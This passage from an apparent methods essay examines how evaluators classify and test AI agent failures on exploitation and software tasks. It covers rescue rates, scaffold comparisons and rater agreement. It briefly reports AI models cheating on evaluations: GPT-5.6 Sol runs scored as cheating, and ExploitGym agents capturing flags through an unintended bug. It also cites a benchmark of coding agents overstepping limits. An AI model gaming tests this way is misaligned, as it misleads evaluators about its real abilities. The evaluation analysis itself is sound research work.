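METR then tried to rescue ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. It returned the environment to that moment, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't make the same mistake. It repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded.

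Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and METR picked them from tasks where it already expected many spurious failures. It also didn't report a control in which the runs restarted from the same points without anyone filtering the actions. METR's protocol warns that results can vary a lot between identical attempts, so some of the four might have succeeded on a second try without the filtering.

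The filtering also gave the agent a judgement that it had failed to make for itself. METR responds that a scaffold could provide this judgement automatically, because the weaker GPT-4 Turbo recognised the mistake in all 20 cases it was shown. But all 20 cases contained the mistake, so the check doesn't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would have rejected a good action.

The six runs that still failed are at least as informative. In half of them, the agent began repeating the same action, or small variations on it, until it ran out of tokens. Removing one mistake had exposed another. A single label for the most important mistake can't show how many others lie behind it, and this affects what an evaluator should do with spurious failures. The possible results follow from a simple formula:

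adjusted success rate = p + (1 − p) × s × r

Here p is the original success rate, s is the share of failures labelled spurious, and r is the share of those that would succeed after a repair. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs and half of its failures are labelled spurious. If the evaluator leaves the failures alone, the score stays at 40%. If the evaluator repairs the spurious failures and four in ten then succeed, as in METR's small experiment, the score rises to 52%. If the evaluator counts every spurious failure as a success, which the guidelines permit, the score rises to 70%.

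Counting a run that failed for an easily fixed reason as a success assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. That may be reasonable when an agent has solved a task but put the answer in the wrong format. It's a poor assumption for exploitation, because an agent that refuses after finding the bug would still have to complete the stages where most runs fail. Evaluators of exploitation should fix the problem and let the agent continue.

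Patching a run partway through is harder in exploitation than in most of METR's tasks, because the target program's memory must be restored along with the agent's files and conversation. If the program restarts, its addresses change and its heap returns to its initial state, so the patched run would not start from the state in which the agent failed.

METR did not use the labels to raise GPT-4o's main score. It reported the share of spurious failures separately, as evidence of how much better a more advanced agent might do. It also said it knew of no simple change that would take a few hours and substantially improve performance. This is in tension with the finding that half the failures seemed easy to fix. Both can be true if the failures needed many different small fixes, or some extra training, but then "easily fixed" applies to each failure separately, not to fixing them all.

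### When too many failures look fixable

METR ran into this problem with a stronger model in its next evaluation. In September 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and found that neither outperformed the best public model it had evaluated. But it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what they could do, because small changes to the scaffold had produced substantial gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

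According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025), the o1 models planned well and were good at writing code in one step, but in basic scaffolds they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. In scaffolds adapted to them, where they advised other agents, performance matched that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. That result reflects the whole system, including the agents that o1 advised.

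So the same score can support different conclusions. If nearly all of a model's failures are real, a low score is fairly good evidence of limited ability, at least with scaffolding that is practical to build. If most are spurious, the score is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability. In its *Resources* for evaluators, METR acknowledges that classification mistakes can push the estimate of ability either way. It will be too low if evaluators class fixable failures as real, and too high if they class real failures as spurious. It may also be too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure that evaluators could label.

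### From GPT-4 to o1

METR has also sorted failures by behaviour rather than into the three classes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. The tasks came from a collection of 170, mostly in software and machine learning, with some in cyber security.

| Failure type | GPT-4 | o1 |
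|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of GPT-4's sampled failures to 6% of o1's, and early abandonment rose from 26% to 50%. The table covers only failures, so when repetition nearly disappears, the other types must make up more of the total. Kwa and colleagues also point out that o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The rise in abandonment therefore doesn't mean that o1 gave up twice as often as GPT-4. Comparing how often they gave up would require the number of abandoned runs as a share of all runs on the same tasks.

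METR's guidelines would class most early abandonment as spurious, which would make half of o1's failures look easy to fix. That's hard to believe for the most difficult tasks. A prompt or some training might well stop an agent from quitting, but the run would still fail if the task were beyond the agent.

Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled with tasks that gave no clear feedback or required them to look for relevant information. Heap exploitation has both features, so the observation fits the silent corruption that Fujiwara and colleagues found in their exploitation runs. But GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, and the proportions in the table shouldn't be applied to current agents or to exploitation.

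### One set of runs, three results

The main purpose of Kwa and colleagues' paper was to introduce the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. Relabelling a failed run as a success, or the reverse, changes the curve and therefore h.

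How METR scores cheating can greatly change its time-horizon estimate for a strong model. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

The shape of the curve partly explains this wide range. When a model succeeds at most tasks in a collection, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends heavily on how a few long tasks are scored. The longest tasks in the 2025 collection took humans about 30 hours. If the 2026 collection had a similar limit, the two higher estimates depend on extending the curve well beyond any task the model attempted.

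Cheating leads more to spurious successes than to spurious failures, but the evaluator faces the same kind of choice. Cheating also occurs in exploitation tests. In *ExploitGym*, for example, agents captured flags through an unintended bug.

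## Testing whether skill or scaffolding caused a failure

An evaluator who suspects that a weak scaffold made an agent fail can improve the scaffold and run the task again. But the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the evaluator also has to rerun the task with nothing changed.

Evaluators can measure how much scaffolding caused a set of failures by changing only the scaffold and counting how many more attempts succeed than in an unchanged rerun. They can test for skill in the same way by keeping the scaffold and swapping in a stronger model. These experiments can also check METR's predictions about which failures are easy to fix.

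### Counting only the extra successes

The rescue rate is the share of failed runs that succeed when repeated with one thing changed. Write it as r_X for a change X, and let r_0 be the share that succeed when repeated with nothing changed. The effect of the change is the difference:

excess rescue = r_X − r_0

Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks. The evaluator reruns all 40 unchanged and the agent solves 6, so r_0 is 15%. The evaluator then reruns the same 40 tasks with a larger budget and the agent solves 10, so r_X is 25%. The excess rescue is 10 percentage points, or four tasks. Without the unchanged rerun, the evaluator would have attributed all ten solves to the larger budget.

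Even the excess of four is uncertain. If we treat the two sets of reruns as independent samples, its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the larger budget may have had no effect. Detecting a true difference between 15% and 25% with 80% probability would take about 250 failed runs in each group, and KEX-bench has only 45 tasks.

The calculation also does not show which of the ten successes were due to the budget. To find why the agent failed on one task, the evaluator would have to run that task many times under both conditions. If the agent solved it in 2 of 20 unchanged runs and 15 of 20 with the larger budget, the budget would be a convincing explanation, but a single success with the larger budget after a failure without it would be much weaker evidence.

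### What changes when nothing changes

Jang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five more times through the 25 Linux tasks in KEX-bench, with a working PoC for each task. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of them, a mean of 10.2, but it solved 21 of the 25 at least once.

An average run therefore left 14.8 tasks unsolved, and the agent solved 10.8 of those in at least one of the other four runs. A rater who read the logs of one run and labelled every failure "missing skill" would have had trouble defending most of the labels, because the same model solved those tasks in other runs with the same scaffold and budget. The rater could still make the different claim that the model lacked the skill to solve them reliably.

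Each of those 10.8 tasks had four extra attempts. The published totals also imply that a single rerun would have rescued between 20% and 43% of the failures, depending on how the successes were spread over the tasks. That rescue rate is r_0 for this agent on these tasks, and a new scaffold or a larger budget has to exceed it before the result helps explain why the agent failed.

On Windows, r_0 was much lower. Five runs solved 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of the 20 tasks, and only seven different tasks in total. By the same arithmetic, one unchanged rerun would have turned between 5% and 12% of the failures into successes. So an evaluator can't reuse an r_0 measured on another set of tasks, even for the same agent. The Windows failures were more consistent, as we would expect if the model lacked the skill, but a missing tool would also make an agent fail the same tasks every time.

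Random variation can also make a useless change look effective. An evaluator who got the Linux run with 8 successes, made a change that did nothing, and then got the run with 13 could report five extra tasks solved. On Windows, the original single run solved seven tasks, but the mean fell to 4.8 over five later runs, for which Jang and colleagues added operational instructions to the prompt. The extra instructions may have hurt performance, but it is at least as likely that the first run was lucky.

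The published counts for web challenges are detailed enough to calculate r_0 exactly. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 challenges in a simple single-agent scaffold. It solved 12 challenges every time, two twice, five once and 11 never, so half of its 90 runs failed. For a randomly chosen failure, another run at the same challenge succeeded about 16% of the time.

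### The same model in two scaffolds

Google's Project Naptime was an early sign of how much scaffolding could matter in binary exploitation. In June 2024, its researchers gave language models that are now long obsolete a debugger, a Python interpreter, a source-code browser and room to reason at length. The top score on the buffer overflow tests in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, rose from 0.05 to 1.00, so the earlier score had clearly understated what the models could do. But Naptime also let the models make several independent attempts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

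KEX-bench's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode is better controlled because only the scaffold changed. The table shows how many tasks the model solved in each setting.

| Setting | Tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, no PoC | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Linux, with PoC | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Windows, with PoC | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 31 | 20 |

Sonnet solved 17 of the 70 only in Claude Code and 6 only in OpenCode. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these 23 would be equally likely to be solved in either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035). This test doesn't need an unchanged rerun because chance is equally likely to help either scaffold. It does assume that the 70 results are independent, which is not quite true because the 25 Linux tasks each appear twice, so the evidence is a little weaker than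 the p-value suggests.

In the same results, Sonnet failed 50 times in OpenCode, and switching to Claude Code fixed 17 of those failures (34%). It failed 39 times in Claude Code, and switching to OpenCode fixed 6 (15%). OpenCode was the worse scaffold overall, but someone who looked only at the second figure might conclude that Claude Code caused 15% of Sonnet's failures there.

The difference was greatest on the nine address leak tasks. Given a PoC, Sonnet leaked an address on six of them in Claude Code and on none in OpenCode. On the six tasks that required control of the instruction pointer, Sonnet succeeded on all six in OpenCode and on five in Claude Code.

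It is less clear what OpenCode did wrong. Jang and colleagues examined the ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code solved with a PoC. On these, OpenCode made 1,800 tool calls and ran its code 160 times, compared with 878 and 48 for Claude Code. But it submitted an answer to the final checker on only five tasks, and on six it ended at the call limit. Jang and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how well they turn attempts into checked results, but acknowledge that they can't establish this from the logs.

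The choice of tasks may exaggerate the contrast. The comparison is between ten successes and ten failures, but a successful run has to reach the checker, while a failed run tends to go on longer. A fairer comparison would include the tasks that both scaffolds solved or both failed.

In the web challenges, Bouchari and colleagues added a second agent to review each action, and then a third to plan the attack. These scaffold changes affected GPT-5's reliability more than the set of tasks it could solve.

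| Scaffold | Solved at least once, of 30 | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| With reviewer | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| With reviewer and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 |

With only one run per challenge, the improvement would probably have looked like new abilities. Repeated runs show that GPT-5 could already solve as many challenges in the simplest scaffold, but less consistently. Changing the model had a larger effect, since GPT-4.1 solved only nine challenges at least once in that scaffold, compared with GPT-5's 19. On these tasks, a lack of skill explains much of GPT-4.1's failure, and scaffolding explains some of GPT-5's inconsistency.

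### More time and larger budgets

A longer time limit is one of the simplest changes to test because the prompts and tools can stay the same. Fujiwara and colleagues raised the limit from 60 to 120 minutes for the challenges their agents had failed. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 then solved 5 of its 17 failed challenges (29%), bringing its total from 11 to 16 of 28. Codex with GPT-5.3 solved 7 of its 12 (58%), bringing its total from 16 to 23.

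But the longer runs were also extra attempts, and Fujiwara and colleagues do not report rerunning the agents unchanged. The agents had already made up to three attempts at each challenge, which makes r_0 lower than it would be after a single failure, though not zero. If an agent solves a challenge in 30% of its attempts, it will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Three more attempts of the same length would then give it a 66% chance of solving the challenge. A few challenges like that could account for much of the improvement.

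The time of each success would help show whether it was due to the longer limit or the extra attempt. If an agent solved a challenge after 40 minutes of a two-hour run, the old limit would not have stopped it, so the success was due to the extra attempt. If it took 90 minutes, that run needed the longer limit. A longer run can therefore serve as its own control, as long as the agent doesn't know its limit and pace itself accordingly. The published results don't include these times.

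In a much smaller experiment, Jang and colleagues did record when a success came. They took five Windows tasks that Codex with GPT-5.4 had failed despite a lot of work and raised the limit from 300 tool calls to 600. The agent solved one of them at call 317, 17 calls past the old limit, after 12 rejected submissions in the first 300 calls.

This still doesn't show that the limit caused the original failure. The researchers had also told the agent to persist and made the scaffold continue automatically, and they don't attribute the success to the budget alone. Another run limited to 300 calls might also have succeeded. If 10% of such failures succeed when rerun unchanged, five reruns will produce at least one success 41% of the time.

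Benkraouda and colleagues changed each agent's setup based on how its failed runs had ended. Codex usually gave up, so they pressed it to continue. Opus 4.7 usually reached its spending limit, so they raised the limit. They then counted how many of the previously failed tasks each agent solved with the new setup.

| Agent | Change | Failures rerun | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | Persistence setting | 47 | 15% |
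| Codex (GPT-5.3) | Persistence and no-give-up settings | 41 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 per challenge, up from $3 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | $5 per challenge, up from $3 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50 planning rounds, up from 30 | 9 | 11% |

They conclude that the agents were limited by competence rather than resources. They didn't repeat any run unchanged, so they have no figure for r_0, but this doesn't weaken their conclusion. Subtracting r_0 can only lower the rescue rate, so the true effect of these changes is probably even smaller than 10–15%. Luck could account for the whole 10–15%, since an unchanged rerun rescued 16% of failures in the simple web scaffold.

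However, the samples are small. The 14% for Opus 4.7 is four rescues in 28, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 32%. Codex also had a lower rescue rate with the stronger push to continue than with the weaker one, which is easier to explain by chance than by the settings.

A more serious problem is that agents can still fail with a larger budget for reasons other than missing skill. Many of the agents that failed again had hit a different limit. Codex stopped giving up and ran out of planning rounds instead, while GPT-5 used its extra rounds and reached its spending limit. Benkraouda and colleagues don't report raising both limits together, and they didn't try another scaffold or set of tools.

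The prompt experiments also suggest that the agents had not reached a fixed limit. GPT-5.4 solved 34% of the NYU-CTF challenges with the standard prompt and 46% when told to reason before each action. Codex went from 28% to 36%. These are single attempts at about 60 challenges, so both these gains and the rescues from larger budgets may be luck. The results do support the narrower conclusion that modestly raising one limit at a time rescues few reverse-engineering failures.

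The rescue rates from doubling the time were two to six times as high in binary exploitation. That could mean that exploitation agents run out of time more often, but the tasks, models, scaffolds and size of the increase all differed. Fujiwara and colleagues also found that the hardest heap and kernel challenges stayed unsolved after two hours. A shortage of time is a poor explanation for those failures. Missing skill and the lack of any way to see what had happened to the heap are both better explanations, but they did not test the second.

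### Logs, hints and working PoCs

Reusing old logs had the largest effect of any change to a binary exploitation scaffold in these studies. Fujiwara and colleagues gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. Across both agents, success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. The logs contained only what the agent had tried and seen, with no human advice.

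Some of this increase may come from how they chose the challenges. If they judged difficulty by the same attempts that produced the 2%, they will have picked some challenges on which the agents had just been unlucky. An agent with a true success rate of 26% will fail six attempts in a row about 16% of the time. That is unlikely to have happened on all eight challenges, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Rerunning the agents without changes would have shown how much it did explain.

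If most of the effect is real, its cause is still unclear. Fujiwara and colleagues attribute it to the agents correcting their strategy. But an agent that starts with the log of an hour's work has in effect had more time, and it also starts with a clear context and a fresh copy of the target. A longer single run would test how much the extra time helps, and a rerun without the log would test how much the fresh start helps. The two-hour runs are close to the first test, but they covered all the unsolved challenges, while the logs covered only eight.

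Either way, the result counts against labelling those runs "missing skill". The models could solve some of the challenges once they knew what had already failed, and a scaffold can provide that information without changing the model.

A working PoC differs from other help because it gives the agent something it had been unable to produce. Across all 11 combinations of agent and model in KEX-bench, providing a PoC raised successes from 37 to 113 out of 495. For Codex with GPT-5.4 on Linux, the increase probably isn't due to chance. The agent solved five of the 25 tasks without a PoC and 12 with one, and it solved at least eight in each of its five repeats with a PoC. Jang and colleagues ran the condition without a PoC only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

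This doesn't mean the scaffold caused the failures without a PoC. Under METR's rules, a failure is still real if the agent needs a task-specific hint to succeed. The experiment clearly shows where in the task the skill was missing, but an agent's success after a change in what it was given isn't enough to establish that scaffolding was the problem. Evaluators have to decide beforehand whether a change supplies the skill or only the conditions for using it. Giving an agent its own log supplies only the conditions, while giving it a human expert's PoC supplies the skill. General documentation for a tool is somewhere in between.

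All 11 combinations of model and scaffold failed one Linux leak task, even when given the PoC. In its run without the PoC, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 learned to trigger the bug reliably, then spent the rest of its 200 calls looking for an address in the wrong kind of kernel object. Judging from the log, the cause appears to be a gap in the model's knowledge, and the other ten failures are consistent with that. But all the combinations used the same set of tools, so they would also all have failed if the task required a tool missing from that set.

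### Two categories from penetration testing

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by whether better tooling would fix them, then tried to confirm the categories by experiment. They studied agents that attack websites and company networks, and left out binary exploitation, which they expect to pose different problems. Their percentages therefore don't apply to binary exploitation, but their method is relevant.

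Two researchers read 200 logs of failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They classified 42% of the failures as Type A, or "capability gaps", in which the agent describes the right attack but can't carry it out because it lacks a tool, uses the wrong syntax, misreads the output or doesn't know enough. The other 58% were Type B, or "complexity barriers", in which the agent has used its tools successfully but forgets what it found, commits to a poor approach too early, explores for too long or fails to connect the steps.

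To test Type A, Deng and colleagues gave one of the five systems, PentestGPT, the tool documentation it had lacked. Its success rate on XBOW, a set of 104 web challenges, rose from 27% to 38%, and they regard this as confirmation. But the rise is much smaller than implied by their claim that better tooling resolves 68% of the failures on XBOW. PentestGPT had failed 73% of the challenges, so a gain of 11 points is a net reduction of only 15% in its failures.

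They later tested a much larger package of tools and documentation in their own system with GPT-5.2. The success rate rose from 54% to 68%, which means a net 30% of the failures became successes. Even this bigger change fixed less than half as many failures as the category would lead us to expect. The rest may have had a second problem that only showed up once the first was fixed, as happened when METR repaired GPT-4o's runs. If so, the researchers could have correctly identified what first went wrong in each log but overestimated how much fixing it would help.

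The evidence on Type B is harder to assess. Deng and colleagues built a planner that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and drops the unpromising ones. They claim that difficulty assessment cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left Type A unchanged. These figures would be consistent if they had rerun the 200 failures and 31% had succeeded, but they describe no such experiment and give no counts. Even then, some of those successes could have been luck unless they had also rerun the failures with the agent unchanged.

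They do give results for each part of their system, added one at a time.

| System, with GPT-5.2 | XBOW challenges solved | Machines taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 2 |
| Planner added | 77% | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 4 |

The machines in the last column belong to GOAD, a practice network where an attack can take ten steps and where a large majority of failures were Type B. Better tools made no difference there, as we would expect from the categories. But GOAD is only one network of five machines, so each improvement in that column is a single machine.

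The table also shows that Type A and Type B don't correspond to weak scaffolding and missing skill. The planner and the memory are software around an unchanged model, so under the definition by intervention, the failures they removed were due to scaffolding. Type B failures persist with better *tools*, but that doesn't mean the model lacks the skill. Type A includes gaps in knowledge that many raters would call missing skill.

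### When one fix depends on another

These experiments are each meant to measure the effect of one change, but that effect can depend on the rest of the setup. Bouchari and colleagues found an example in a web challenge that required two actions at almost the same moment. Their own scaffolds performed one action at a time, which seems enough to explain the failure. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 could have run agents in parallel, but it never identified the need to and also failed. If GPT-5 would also have missed that need, a better scaffold alone would not have helped it.

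The agent in the invented attack on the note-keeping service may have had the same difficulty. It needed a way to keep its remark about the library, which a permanent notes file would have provided, and the judgement to act on that remark, which a stronger model might have had. Suppose an evaluator reruns 40 failures of this sort under four conditions. The table gives the number of successes in two imaginary cases.

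| Rerun | Case 1: both fixes needed | Case 2: either fix enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 6 | 6 |
| Notes file | 6 | 16 |
| Stronger model | 6 | 16 |
| Both | 26 | 16 |

In case 1, adding the notes file and using the stronger model together produce 20 extra successes, but neither produces any alone. Whichever fix the evaluator adds first appears useless, and the second gets credit for all 20. In case 2, each fix alone produces 10 extra successes, and the two together also produce 10, so adding up their separate effects would explain 200% of the improvement.

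A claim such as "60% of the failures were due to skill and 40% to scaffolding" therefore has no single correct value when the fixes interact. An evaluator could average over the two possible orders, which in case 1 gives ten successes to each fix. That is a reasonable convention, but it would hide the most useful fact about case 1, which is that nobody should bother with either fix alone. The interaction is easy to calculate from the four results:

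interaction = excess rescue from both − excess rescue from the first − excess rescue from the second

It is +20 tasks in case 1 and −10 tasks in case 2. The separate effects add up to the combined effect only when it is zero, so a percentage split is meaningful only in that case.

Deng and colleagues added their parts in one fixed order, so the single machine credited to memory was gained with the tools and planner already in place, and memory might have achieved nothing without them. Their results may also show something like case 2. PentestGPT rose from 27% to 38% with better documentation, and from 27% to 42% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. If GPT-5 had already learned what was in the documentation, the two gains would overlap, but Deng and colleagues don't report testing GPT-5 with the added documentation.

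KEX-bench has a set of four results from real exploitation tasks, although Jang and colleagues didn't design it for this purpose. They ran both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both scaffolds. These are the numbers of Linux tasks solved with a PoC, out of 25:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 19 |

The agent gains 17 tasks from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If we change the model first, the stronger model accounts for 8 of them and the scaffold for 9. If we change the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for −2 and the model for 19. The share due to skill is therefore 47% or 112%, depending on the order. Each number comes from one run per task, and Jang and colleagues confirm matched conditions only for Sonnet, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, a single percentage can't show that Claude Code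 helped Sonnet a lot but didn't help Haiku.

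## How often human raters agree

Reruns are expensive, so most explanations of why agents fail still come from people reading logs. If two people often label the same log differently, a published breakdown of failures partly reflects who read the logs. Researchers can check for this by having at least two people label the same logs independently and comparing their labels.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

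Suppose two raters sort the same 100 failed runs by cause and can choose only between skill and scaffolding.

| | Rater B: skill | Rater B: scaffolding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: skill | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Rater A: scaffolding | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They gave 75 runs the same label, so their raw agreement is 75%. But both raters chose "skill" for most runs, so they would often have matched even if they had handed out their labels at random. Both would have said "skill" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of runs and "scaffolding" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes chance agreement 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 40% they achieved:

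kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. Under the guidelines cited in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial", but these names are only conventions.

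Whether 0.375 is good enough depends on what the labels are for. Rater A blames skill for 75% of the failures and rater B for 70%, so either rater's labels would give a similar rough proportion. The labels are less useful to an engineer who wants to find the runs that the scaffold spoiled, because rater A lists 25 such runs and rater B lists 30, but only 15 are on both lists.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 runs, the 95% interval around 0.375 goes from about 0.16 to 0.59.

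Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In all three cases below, the raters disagree on 25 runs, split 15 and 10 as before.

| Both say skill | Both say scaffolding | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 60 | 15 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 74 | 1 | 75% | −0.06 |

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports this effect in its comparison of human and language-model labels. Some kappas were slightly below zero despite high raw agreement, which the paper attributes largely to the rarity of the violations. Rarity can have that effect, but a low kappa for a rare label can still reflect real disagreement. In the bottom row of the table, at least one rater chose "scaffolding" for 26 runs, and the raters agreed on only one of them. A reader who saw only the 75% agreement would not know this. Publishing the full table of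 counts takes only a few lines and makes the disagreement visible.

### No figure for binary exploitation

No one seems to have published how often human raters agree on why an agent failed at binary exploitation, or on how far it got. The poster by Fujiwara and colleagues doesn't report how often its two experts disagreed before they discussed their labels.

The team could have calculated a kappa from labels it already had, since both experts chose from the same five stages. The estimate would have been imprecise, because the two agents failed 29 times between them, counting each challenge once per agent. If the raters had labelled one run for each failure and reached a kappa of 0.375, with the same chance agreement as in the example, the 95% interval would have been about 0 to 0.8. Labelling several attempts at each challenge would have helped, but less than labelling the same number of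 attempts at new challenges, because attempts at the same challenge tend to fail in similar ways.

The reverse-engineering study by Nishizaka and colleagues and the penetration-testing study by Deng and colleagues also relied on two raters and discussion, and neither reports an agreement coefficient. Nishizaka and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be subjective.

Discussion sometimes improves labels. If one rater noticed a restart at message 212 and the other missed it, they will probably settle on a better label than the second rater would have given alone. But the less confident rater may also just give way. In both cases, the final labels agree completely, whether the raters initially agreed on 95% of the runs or 50%, so their initial agreement can be measured only from the labels they gave before the discussion.

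The reverse-engineering and penetration-testing studies had a practical reason for not reporting kappa. Deng and colleagues used open coding, in which raters make up categories as they read, and Nishizaka and colleagues derived their four weaknesses by grouping the problems they found in the logs. Raters who make up their own categories have no common list on which to compare answers. To compare them, they first have to agree on a list and then apply it independently, preferably to logs they didn't use to write it. Neither study reports having raters independently apply an agreed list.

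The closest agreement figure from security work is for labels that record which stages of a challenge an agent completed. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges that involved web attacks, privilege escalation and similar skills, but not binary exploitation. It used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, and raters marked each checkpoint as passed or failed.

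Four raters labelled 60 transcripts, with two raters per transcript and 30 transcripts per rater. The mean kappa between pairs of raters was 0.78. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two raters and missing labels, was 0.819. This is good agreement, as we would expect when raters have a published solution and only need to look for specific events.

However, these figures would probably be lower for a single label such as "last stage completed". Each challenge has one solution path, so when a run stalls early, raters can easily agree that it missed the later checkpoints. Suppose a challenge has eight checkpoints and two raters always place the agent's last success one checkpoint apart. They would still agree on seven of the eight checkpoints, or 87.5%. If half the labels were passes, kappa would be about 0.75, even though the raters never agreed on where the agent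 stopped. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' raters surely did better than that, but their kappa can't be used to estimate agreement among the experts in the exploitation poster, who recorded the last stage completed.

### Agreement about other agents

The nearest evidence on cause and behaviour labels comes from agents that have nothing to do with security. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a list of 14 types of failure, now known as MAST, for systems in which several agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of logs from 127 such systems, labelled with the agent and step that caused each failure. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked every error they could find in the logs of agents that fixed software or searched for information.

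| Study | What the raters labelled | Raters | Transcripts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Which of the 14 types occurred | 3 | 5 in each of three rounds | Kappa of 0.24, then 0.92, then 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The responsible agent and step | 3 | 184, divided among the raters | Raters unsure of 15–30% of their labels |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The type and location of every error | 4 | A separate set of 63 | Described as "high" |

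MAST is the most informative of the three because Cemri and colleagues published their low agreement score as well as their high ones. In the first round, three experts independently applied the initial definitions to five transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.24. They then discussed those transcripts and split, merged, deleted and rewrote categories until they agreed. They independently labelled five new transcripts in each of the next two rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.92 in the second and 0.84 in the third.

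The raters produced the two high figures before discussing those transcripts, but after discussing at length what the categories meant. The figures show that three people who wrote the definitions together can apply them consistently. A new team that had only the written definitions might agree less often, perhaps closer to the first-round rate. The transcripts also came from the same pool of about 150 that the project had used to develop the categories, so some raters may have read them before.

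The paper's introduction gives a headline agreement figure of 0.88 for 15 transcripts. But 0.88 is exactly the mean of the second and third rounds, which had ten transcripts between them. The mean of all three rounds is 0.67. Leaving out the first round is reasonable for testing the final definitions, but that round's 0.24 is a better guide than 0.88 to how well experts will agree when they first use a new list of failure types.

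Each round also covered only five transcripts, so with 14 types, each rater made just 70 yes-or-no decisions per round. The accuracy and kappa that Cemri and colleagues give for their automated annotator imply that about 15% of the answers were yes, so chance agreement was about 74%. On that basis, a typical pair of raters disagreed on about 14 of the 70 decisions in the first round, one or two in the second and three in the third. The improvement after the first round is probably real, but the later fall in kappa from 0.92 to 0.84 reflects a change of only one or two decisions.

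Zhang and colleagues divided the logs among their three experts, who marked the labels they were unsure of and then settled those labels by discussion. The 15–30% therefore measures the raters' doubt before discussion. It isn't a disagreement rate, because a rater's doubt about a label doesn't determine whether another rater would choose the same one. It does suggest that identifying the step where a run went wrong is hard even for people who do it full time for a research project.

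Two newer results are much further apart. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents working together had properly established the facts they relied on, for example by confirming a count before reporting it. The experts' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.398. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates failures caused by the agent's limitations from those caused by faulty tasks. Its human raters reached a kappa of 0.929 on runs from a software-engineering benchmark.

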